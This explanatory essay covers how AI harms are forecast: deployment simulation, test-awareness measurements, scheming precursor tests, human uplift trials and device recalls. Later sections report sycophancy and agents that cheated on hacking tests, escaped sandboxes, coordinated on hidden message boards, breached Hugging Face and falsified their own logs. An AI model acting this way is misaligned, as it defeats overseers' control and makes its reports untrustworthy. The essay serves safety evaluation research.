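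The worst errors came mostly from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was software, since fixed, that generated the simulated replies differently from the live product. This is fairly encouraging, because engineers can fix a simulator but can't stop users from changing what they ask. But the team proposed this explanation after seeing the errors, and the test is whether later forecasts improve.

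The conversations also change while a model is in use. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models, though OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots, because one task can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files. Letting an unreleased agent run those commands on live systems could cause the damage that the testers are trying to forecast, so the team had another AI model simulate the response to each command. They gave this simulator a copy of the code as it stood at the time, the original conversation, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services. An AI judge, GPT-5.4, then compared a real and a simulated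 version of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. A better judge might still be able to tell the two apart.

### Who checks the forecasts

OpenAI built the models, made the forecasts and graded the replies. It registered its predictions publicly, which made them harder to change quietly, and published figures detailed enough for readers to find weaknesses in the headline results. But the conversations it holds are private, so outsiders can't repeat the main comparison.

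The same OpenAI model graded both the simulated replies and the real ones, so a close match shows only that the simulation predicted the grader's later verdicts, which may be wrong. If the grader missed half of all overdoses, the forecast and the measured rate might both be 11 per 100,000 when the true rate was 22. OpenAI had checked its graders for earlier reports. For dishonest behaviours, however, the graders often rely on the tested model's written reasoning to reveal what it intended, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly.

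There is little later evidence. OpenAI also published estimates for GPT-5.5 before its release, which could have provided a second test. But in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next family of models, OpenAI says it has changed the simulation too much to compare those estimates fairly with what happened. It promises to prioritise such comparisons in future. The changes may well have been improvements, but a forecaster can't build up a track record if the measuring method changes between forecast and outcome.

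More encouragingly, the same report gives a median error of a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for dishonest behaviour when OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on the model's own conversations. Because the conversations were GPT-5.5's own, these figures measure only the simulator's error. OpenAI also simulated its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, as a coding agent. It found more serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5, such as deleting data without permission, and its monitoring of real use inside the company showed an increase of similar size. However, this was only partly a forecast, because some of the replayed tasks came from staff who were already using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

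### Using public conversations

Outside researchers could run a similar exercise on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gave people free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues had three newer models continue 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given way about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

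A companion piece, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat estimates and real rates across five models, with 95% of the estimates within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to that in real use, although nobody had selected the conversations to provoke it. An outside group looking for this behaviour could in principle have found it without OpenAI's help.

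For the six behaviours most closely tied to working as an agent, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors in the estimates were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. WildChat's users mostly had short chats, and about 3% of the sampled conversations were only a greeting. Outsiders also can't read a model's raw reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader made the estimates only somewhat worse on average, but errors about whether a model was concealing its uncertainty roughly tripled.

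Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They admit that the judge may have been "marking its own homework". The ranking barely changed when they used a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

### Experience of use without experience of harm

Deployment simulation can let testers discover a failure that isn't in any record, and estimate how common it will be, before it affects a user. As far as OpenAI knows, GPT-5 had never shown its users calculator hacking, but the behaviour appeared when GPT-5.1 continued their conversations in simulation. People can therefore learn about some of an AI system's harms without waiting for incidents.

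Forecasts made by replaying past conversations require records of use, which exist only because a company released an earlier model. The first health assistant would have had no conversations to replay. Someone who thinks knowledge has to come from experience could fairly say that the method confirms this, because earlier users supplied the experience and took the risk. But those users mostly asked ordinary questions, which are useful for forecasting even if nobody was hurt.

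The records also become less useful as products change. Once the health assistant can order medicine from a pharmacy, parents will make requests that don't appear in last month's conversations, and testers will have to guess them. Williams and colleagues say their results shouldn't be taken as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

Rare failures are also hard to forecast, because a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI says the method, as used in the study, can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and the rule of three gives a limit of the same order for samples this size. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could deliberately oversample risky conversations and correct for it afterwards. They still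 recommend separate tests for rare disasters, especially ones that new abilities might make possible. Most of the harms that worry people who doubt testing are rare disasters, so good forecasts of ordinary lying and harassment shouldn't reassure them much.

### Whether models can tell a test from real use

Replaying real conversations also helps with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2. They gave a complete transcript to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how people will monitor or grade it.

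| Source of the transcript | Identified as a test when asked | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The copy identified between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. It mistook real conversations for tests mainly when people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

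These figures show that GPT-5.2 could recognise a test when asked to, but not that it had noticed the test while doing the task. On SWE-Bench, the copy that was asked recognised every transcript as a test, yet the model doing the task never wrote that someone was testing its alignment. It may have been right not to, since SWE-Bench tests ability. A model could also notice a test without writing that down.

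AI monitors read the model's reasoning and judged that its belief that it was being tested had affected its decisions much more in tests for scheming than in real or simulated conversations. But monitors can only interpret what the model wrote, so their judgements don't establish that this belief changed its behaviour. To establish that, testers would have to keep a task the same, add or remove the signs of a test, and see whether the behaviour changed.

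The figures still affect how far we can trust a clean result, since a model that recognises every test might behave well only in tests. Replayed conversations are better evidence, because the copy of GPT-5.2 labelled real and simulated conversations as tests about equally often.

This advantage may not last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September with a more capable model, describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Several models had produced the original records, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models rather than clues in the simulation. Astra also drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did better by a similar margin on tasks where neither model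 voiced awareness of being tested. That is some evidence that Astra didn't behave better simply because it recognised the simulation, though it doesn't rule out awareness that was absent from its written reasoning.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also examined Astra before release. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo had only three days, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

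A model that suspects it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra into simulated hacking exercises, where it sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra often considered that the whole setting might be fake, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its behaviour. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the test overstates the danger. But the institute notes that in real incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

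### Early-warning tests for scheming

Deployment simulation forecasts fairly common behaviour in models that are nearly ready for release. Developers also use tests of precursor capabilities to learn when a dangerous ability is approaching. Apollo Research checked one set of these tests, for scheming, in July 2025 and found that they were of limited use for prediction (*Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power*, 2025).

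Scheming is the ability to work deceptively towards a goal that conflicts with what a model's developers or users want. In May 2024 Apollo wrote tests for two skills it thought scheming would require. In tests of reasoning about itself, a model might have to send an email containing a mild swear word, discover that a filter was scrambling its output, and switch the filter off. In tests of reasoning about what others know, it might have to order supplies for a party to reveal a baby's sex without letting the user see the doctor's email. That December Apollo published tests for scheming itself, so it could then check whether the earlier tests would have given warning.

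Apollo ran the precursor tests and the scheming tests on 22 models, 100 times per test. Each test had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones. Apollo then looked for a pair of thresholds that would work as an alarm. For instance, a pair would work if no model scoring below 0.3 on the precursor tests ever scored above 0.1 on the scheming tests. Some pairs rarely missed a scheming model, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high that hardly any model could reach it. At many of the more useful settings, some models scored below the precursor threshold but above the scheming threshold.

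A precursor should also be easier than the ability it is meant to precede. The easy and medium precursor tests mostly met this condition, but the hard ones did not. Apollo thinks the hard tests depended too much on a single unusual insight, that something was altering the model's output. Even very capable models rarely reach that insight, so they never looked for the filter and scored zero. Barnett and Thiergart had warned that precursor tests require developers to assume a dangerous ability can't appear without its precursor. Here, some models that could scheme in the tests would have failed the precursor test, which suggests either that the assumption was false or that the test measured the precursor poorly.

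Across all the models, precursor scores explained little of the variation in scheming scores. The easy versions of the precursor tests were somewhat useful predictors, while the hard ones were uninformative or misleading. After seeing both sets of scores, Apollo could search for the combinations that worked best. A developer using the tests as intended would have had to choose a threshold in advance and would probably have made worse predictions.

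Apollo judged this predictive power clearly insufficient for high-stakes use. AI companies' safety frameworks rely on precursor tests to decide when to add safeguards, so a missed warning could leave a dangerous model without them. The evidence is modest, since Apollo describes the analysis as less rigorous than a published paper and both sets of tests had flaws. The scheming tests mixed what models could do with what they tended to do, which made the results harder to predict from tests of skill alone. Other precursor tests may work better. But Apollo was only trying to predict one set of its own tests from another, without the complications of real users or changing products. Apollo recommends testing for the dangerous ability directly wherever possible.

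## Whether a model's test results predict harm to people

Deployment simulation aims to forecast what a model will write. Even a perfect forecast would not be enough to predict injuries, because those also depend on what people ask, which answers they believe and what they do next.

Suppose the forecast for the invented health assistant is exactly right, and its wrong doses reach about two children a day, as in the earlier example. But a correct answer can also end in an overdose, for instance when a parent mistakes a tablespoon for a teaspoon. If that happens after one correct answer in 100,000, then at a million conversations a day it adds ten children. The daily total is

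N × [r × a + (1 − r) × m],

where N is the number of conversations, r is the rate of dangerous answers, a is the share of those that parents act on, and m is the share of other answers that still lead to a dangerous dose. Tests of the model's output measure only r.

Twelve dangerous doses a day might still be an improvement. If the same parents would have given 30 a day after using a search engine, the assistant prevents more than it causes. To find out, researchers have to compare people who have the assistant with people who don't, preferably in a randomised trial, which assigns people to the groups by chance.

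### Chatbots as medical advisers

In a 2024 trial, Oxford researchers gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, terrible headache (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions worth considering.

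The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which did well at naming conditions.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in a participant's conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

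Roughly a quarter of the cases failed because the models never received the information they needed. The team read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 participants left important details out of their first message, and only seven of them supplied those details later. More cases failed when participants had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were right, so people were hardly better than chance at picking the good suggestions.

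The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The two groups did about as well as each other at choosing what to do, which matters more for harm, since someone who calls an ambulance for a brain haemorrhage doesn't need to know its name. About 43% of all participants chose correctly, compared with 56% for the models alone. The trial is therefore good evidence that these chatbots failed to help, but only weak evidence that they would leave people worse off than a search engine would.

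A company with only test scores would have expected users to do better. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores on a scenario's conditions were largely uncorrelated with how users did on that scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users' success rate was below 20%.

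Simulated patients were not much better at predicting how real people would do. The team had another AI model play the participant in 300 conversations. It named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' choices about what to do also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly. Where simulated patients did ten percentage points better at choosing what to do, real people did only two or three points better, and for naming conditions there was no relationship between the two groups' results. A company that tests its health assistant on simulated parents could therefore be badly misled about how well real parents would do with it.

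The study tested 2024 models and paid participants £2.25 to imagine being ill. A frightened person might describe symptoms more or less carefully than those participants did. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that they are.

### Novices in a laboratory

The worry about biological weapons is that a model will help its users too well. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help beginners do laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone on tasks that together simulated that process, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks used a stand-in virus and left out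 some of the steps in a real attempt.

Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters and with models more than doubling it.

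Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. The estimated improvement on a typical task was 1.42 times, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI models also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of 22 steps. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. These results suggest that a modest benefit is more likely than none.

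Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. At that rate, about 21 people in the group with models would have succeeded, but only four did. The predicted ratio between the two groups' success rates, 2.25, still lies inside the trial's confidence interval. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the forecasters underestimated how hard the tasks were, but much weaker evidence that they were wrong about how much the models would help.

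Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. Götting and colleagues found in 2025 that the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written and computer-based biology problems, with and without access to models of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Access to models raised the novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

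The same generation of models therefore looked better than most experts when tested alone, more than tripled novices' scores on paper, and made little or no measurable difference to whether novices finished the laboratory work. The comparison is loose, since the tasks and the people differed, and only ten people did most of the written questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Still, the drop is large and has plausible explanations. The models often gave wrong answers on the cloning task, and a beginner may not notice the errors. Some of the work also depends on manual and visual skill, and both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

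### Errors in both directions

In both trials, people got less help from the models than the models' test scores suggested. The scores therefore underestimate the harm from a medical adviser, because patients get less help than expected, and overestimate the harm from weapons misuse, because novices do too. Anyone correcting a score for human use has to know first whether the harm comes from people getting help or from their failing to get it.

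Zhang and colleagues warn that tests for misuse could also either overstate or understate what people can do with a model. In most tests a model answers a question once, whereas a determined person can spend hours on it, compare several models and ask again. Assisted novices usually scored below the best model working alone, with 25% against 49% on one molecular biology test. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, they scored 28% against 21% for the best model alone, so a company would have been wrong to treat its model's own score there as the upper limit.

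The laboratory trial could also understate the danger. Its participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues say their results shouldn't be used as a worst-case estimate, particularly if someone connects a model to tools that automate laboratory work. An attacker with a biology degree would also be better able than their volunteers to spot a wrong answer.

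### Recalls of AI medical devices

Regulators' records of what went wrong with products already on sale provide a different kind of evidence. In the United States, nearly all AI medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and doesn't have to try it on patients first. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, more than three quarters of these devices are for radiology, so most are tools such as image-reading software, not chatbots.

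*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to the US Food and Drug Administration's recall records. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices, some of them several times, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (interval 1.6 to 4.7) for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it. No reported validation meant there was no published sign that anyone had tested the device on patients or patient data. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

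Nobody randomly assigned devices to be tested or not, so the link between testing and fewer recalls doesn't show that testing prevents them. Companies that validate their products may also write better software or make simpler products. Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty, period of clearance and whether the maker was publicly traded, but they couldn't adjust for everything. Being made by a public company was associated with an even larger increase in the odds of a recall, 5.9 times, though a stock market listing probably doesn't itself make software worse.

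A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much such differences can matter. It examined 903 devices, of which makers had recalled 43. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study, 7.2% for those whose documents left this unclear, and 2.6% for those with one. But makers had recalled 12% of products that combined software with hardware and only 2% of those that were software alone. After adjusting for this and much else, the study estimated that the recall rate was 1.39 times as high when information about a clinical study was missing. The range around that estimate, 0.84 to 3.52, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

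That doesn't settle the matter either, because they also adjusted for the problems that users and makers reported after sale. If poor testing leads to problems that then lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect they were looking for.

The cause may not matter for prediction. A hospital choosing between two scanners can reasonably treat a missing study as a warning, even if the study would have prevented nothing. A regulator deciding whether to require studies does need to know the cause, and could learn more by requiring them for some devices before others. These papers compare devices that had studies with devices that didn't, so they don't show that devices with better test results hurt fewer people. Recalls also don't measure injuries directly, and a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale.

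How people use the devices also matters. The most frequently reported kind of problem, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices, was that people had not used the device as its maker expected.

### Measuring how much a model helps

If neither a model's answers nor its exam scores can stand in for what people do with it, testers can measure that directly. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want developers to do this routinely for dangerous tasks. They define harmful capability uplift as

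U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it),

where the people without it still have search engines and other ordinary tools. In the laboratory trial, U for the core tasks was 0.79. They recommend a third condition in which the model works alone, to show whether people add anything or merely pass on its answers.

The ratio can mislead when success is rare. If nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a reason for the closest scrutiny. But in a trial the size of the laboratory one, a single success with models and none without would also make U infinite, and that could easily happen by chance.

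In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights published a study of this kind, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They had non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with a model or with only a search engine. One group wrote its plans without the model and revised them with it the next day, so the team could separate help in making a plan from help in improving one. Specialists then scored each plan without knowing which group it came from. They rated the instructions in some of the model-assisted plans on a par with an expert's, but the team confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks, so ratings of the instructions alone would have exaggerated what the model added. The scores are still specialists' opinions of written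 plans, and the laboratory trial is a reason to doubt that a better plan means a similar gain in practice.

Good trials take a lot of work. Vaccaro and colleagues want a study to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold improvement as an example of such an effect. If the success rate without the model were 6.6%, as in the laboratory trial, detecting a fivefold improvement would take only 50 or 60 people in each group. But a model that doubled the success rate of everyone who tried to make a weapon would also double the expected number of successes, if the number of people trying stayed the same. Detecting a doubling would take more than 500 people in each group. At 39 four-hour sessions per person, that is about 160,000 hours of laboratory work.

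*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes an attempt to run volunteers through a test protocol, argues that aiming for statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies". It recommends instead describing in detail how people's behaviour changes when they have the model. That would probably reveal more about why the model's help succeeds or fails, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs some idea of how large the effect is.

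Ethics limits these trials more firmly than money does, because researchers can't ask participants to make a real weapon. Each trial has to use a safer task, and someone has to show that success at it predicts success at the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether results on one safe task predict results on others, then using a measure of similarity to extend the conclusion to the dangerous task. That last step would remain untested. Their main text sets a modest standard for a good prediction, equivalent to explaining a quarter of the variation between results. The appendix sets a lower one, a correlation of 0.25, which would explain about 6%.

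Even a safe task can produce something dangerous, such as a usable plan or a published method. An advisory board that included specialists in biosecurity and national security reviewed the laboratory trial before publication. Vaccaro and colleagues want government institutes to register such studies in secret. Obtaining consent also doesn't change the fact that volunteers have less reason to persist than attackers do and have nothing to hide.

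Because human trials take months, Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift. They would then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores and run human trials only in the worrying cases. This method depends on the relationship between scores and uplift, which was close to absent in the Oxford trial but may be stronger for other tasks. Little past data is available for estimating that relationship. Of the nine earlier evaluations they list, four give no uplift figure, and only one has public data. Two Anthropic reports give different figures for the same model's uplift on bioweapons planning, 2.1 and 1.5.

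As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of models released that year. The trial by Hong and colleagues ended in August 2025 and was published in February 2026. Two of the three companies had released new models before the eight weeks were over.

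## Which harms testers foresaw and which they missed

Forecasts and trials can be compared with outcomes only when someone has already decided which harm to measure. Some harms happen because no one wrote a test for them, and others because the company carried on despite test results that showed the risk. These failures can be told apart by asking whether anyone had named this kind of harm beforehand, whether there was a test for it, what the results were, and whether anyone acted on them.

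A harm that nobody named before it happened supports the view that we learn about harms only from incidents. If people named the harm, tested for it and then ignored the result, the failure was in management and provides little evidence about what tests can reveal.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had recognised the problem by 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. It doesn't report that anyone was hurt, but it acknowledges that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional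 reliance.

People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company's published description of how its models should behave discouraged it. But OpenAI had no release test for it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, and had not yet turned that work into a test that models had to pass. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users.

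In the tests OpenAI did run, the model did well on fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, although several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI went with the users' reactions over the experts' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

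A larger A/B test might not have helped. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. Its A/B tests also use those ratings, along with users' preferences between answers and their usage patterns. The same kind of approval that probably helped cause the fault therefore also helped clear the model for release, much as the hospital's filter and pharmacist relied on the same reference table. OpenAI adds that several changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination.

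Three days of public use revealed a fault that the tests had missed, but testers could have found it beforehand by showing the model a foolish plan and checking whether it praised the plan. Public use did show how much the fault mattered. OpenAI says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a main focus of its safety work.

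After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch. A year later, its deployment simulation tracked whether models encouraged users to depend on them emotionally.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In one of its tests, ExploitGym, an AI agent has to turn a software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but some reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

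According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

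People had named the general danger long before. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues listed attacking computer systems while evading detection among the abilities that testers should look for. Some security firms had seen small versions of it. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) describes a prototype agent from Horizon3.ai that got out of a co-founder's home network in 2019 and began scanning other systems. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) reported that by March 2026 there was a public test of whether agents can escape a sandbox, the sealed environment in which testers run them.

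The closest warning came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. The warning was good, but METR had not predicted that the agents involved in July would be trying to pass a test.

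There was also direct evidence about one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol. In an evaluation published on 26 June, METR (2026) reported that it had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating made the main result almost useless. METR was estimating how long a task the model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

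METR nevertheless called the misbehaviour "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment". OpenAI had noticed the model cheating and hiding misbehaviour, and had told METR, so METR inferred that OpenAI would probably notice something worse. METR added that it would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

On the day METR published this, agents in an ExploitGym run took control of a shared software repository inside OpenAI's research network. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm the next day, which fits METR's argument that OpenAI would notice trouble. But the argument didn't address how OpenAI would respond, which was what mattered over the following two weeks. METR had also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but a different model did most of the damage.

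Other testers were finding the same habit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked had attempted to cheat in its hacking tests. AISI published this on 21 July, too late to serve as a public warning. The Decoder gives the rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4, the oldest of the OpenAI models, had the highest rate, so nobody could have used these rates to tell which model was likely to do the most damage. AISI points out that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays the same.

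AISI also describes a test that it had accidentally made impossible. The model kept looking for a way to cheat and eventually tried to reach AISI's own systems from an outside service. Impossible tasks also mattered at OpenAI. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### What OpenAI noticed in May and June

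OpenAI's report describes some events that staff noticed at the time and others that investigators reconstructed afterwards. Only the events staff noticed at the time can count as warnings that someone failed to act on.

In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the shared repository, and some agents got onto the internet without permission. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also found forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders followed an alarm to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the repository to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

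On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the repository. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The company took the repository offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were on the internet again. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

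OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't understood the significance of the messages. It accepts that, with hindsight, some signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Some evidence falls between the two kinds, because OpenAI had it but hadn't yet looked for the pattern. When investigators searched old training records after the breach, they found that the research model had cheated and probed its surroundings more as training went on, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. A search in June might have found the same trend, but OpenAI says that hindsight helped it improve its methods for finding such behaviour.

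OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. Staff who used it saw failures that the company's release tests had missed. In one, the model had been told to post its results only on an internal channel, but the task's public instructions said to publish them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so that it could follow the public instructions. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

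OpenAI presented this as a success for gradual release, and it was a fair example. It published the account on 20 July, the day it worked out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The two accounts don't conflict, since the agents in the hacking tests ran without many of the safeguards the company had added for its staff. But OpenAI knew that a persistent model might spend an hour looking for a way out, and that knowledge was evidently not enough to make the hacking tests secure.

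### What surprised an investigator

Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR employees on the independent investigation, later described five things she had been wrong about at the start. She had imagined a few agents escaping separately, but found over a thousand working in teams. She had assumed that reports of agents leaving each other notes were garbled or described occasional contact, but found several active message boards.

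Cotra had also thought that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, but they had already worked out how to produce them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the automated scorer, which they believed would check how they had got the answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check. Her other two surprises were that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and that agents worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small falsifications of this kind.

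Most of what the agents did surprised Cotra, even though she works for the organisation that had warned about rogue deployments. METR and AISI had foreseen or measured the general kind of misbehaviour, but they measured cheating by scoring each run individually, which can't show what hundreds of agents will do together.

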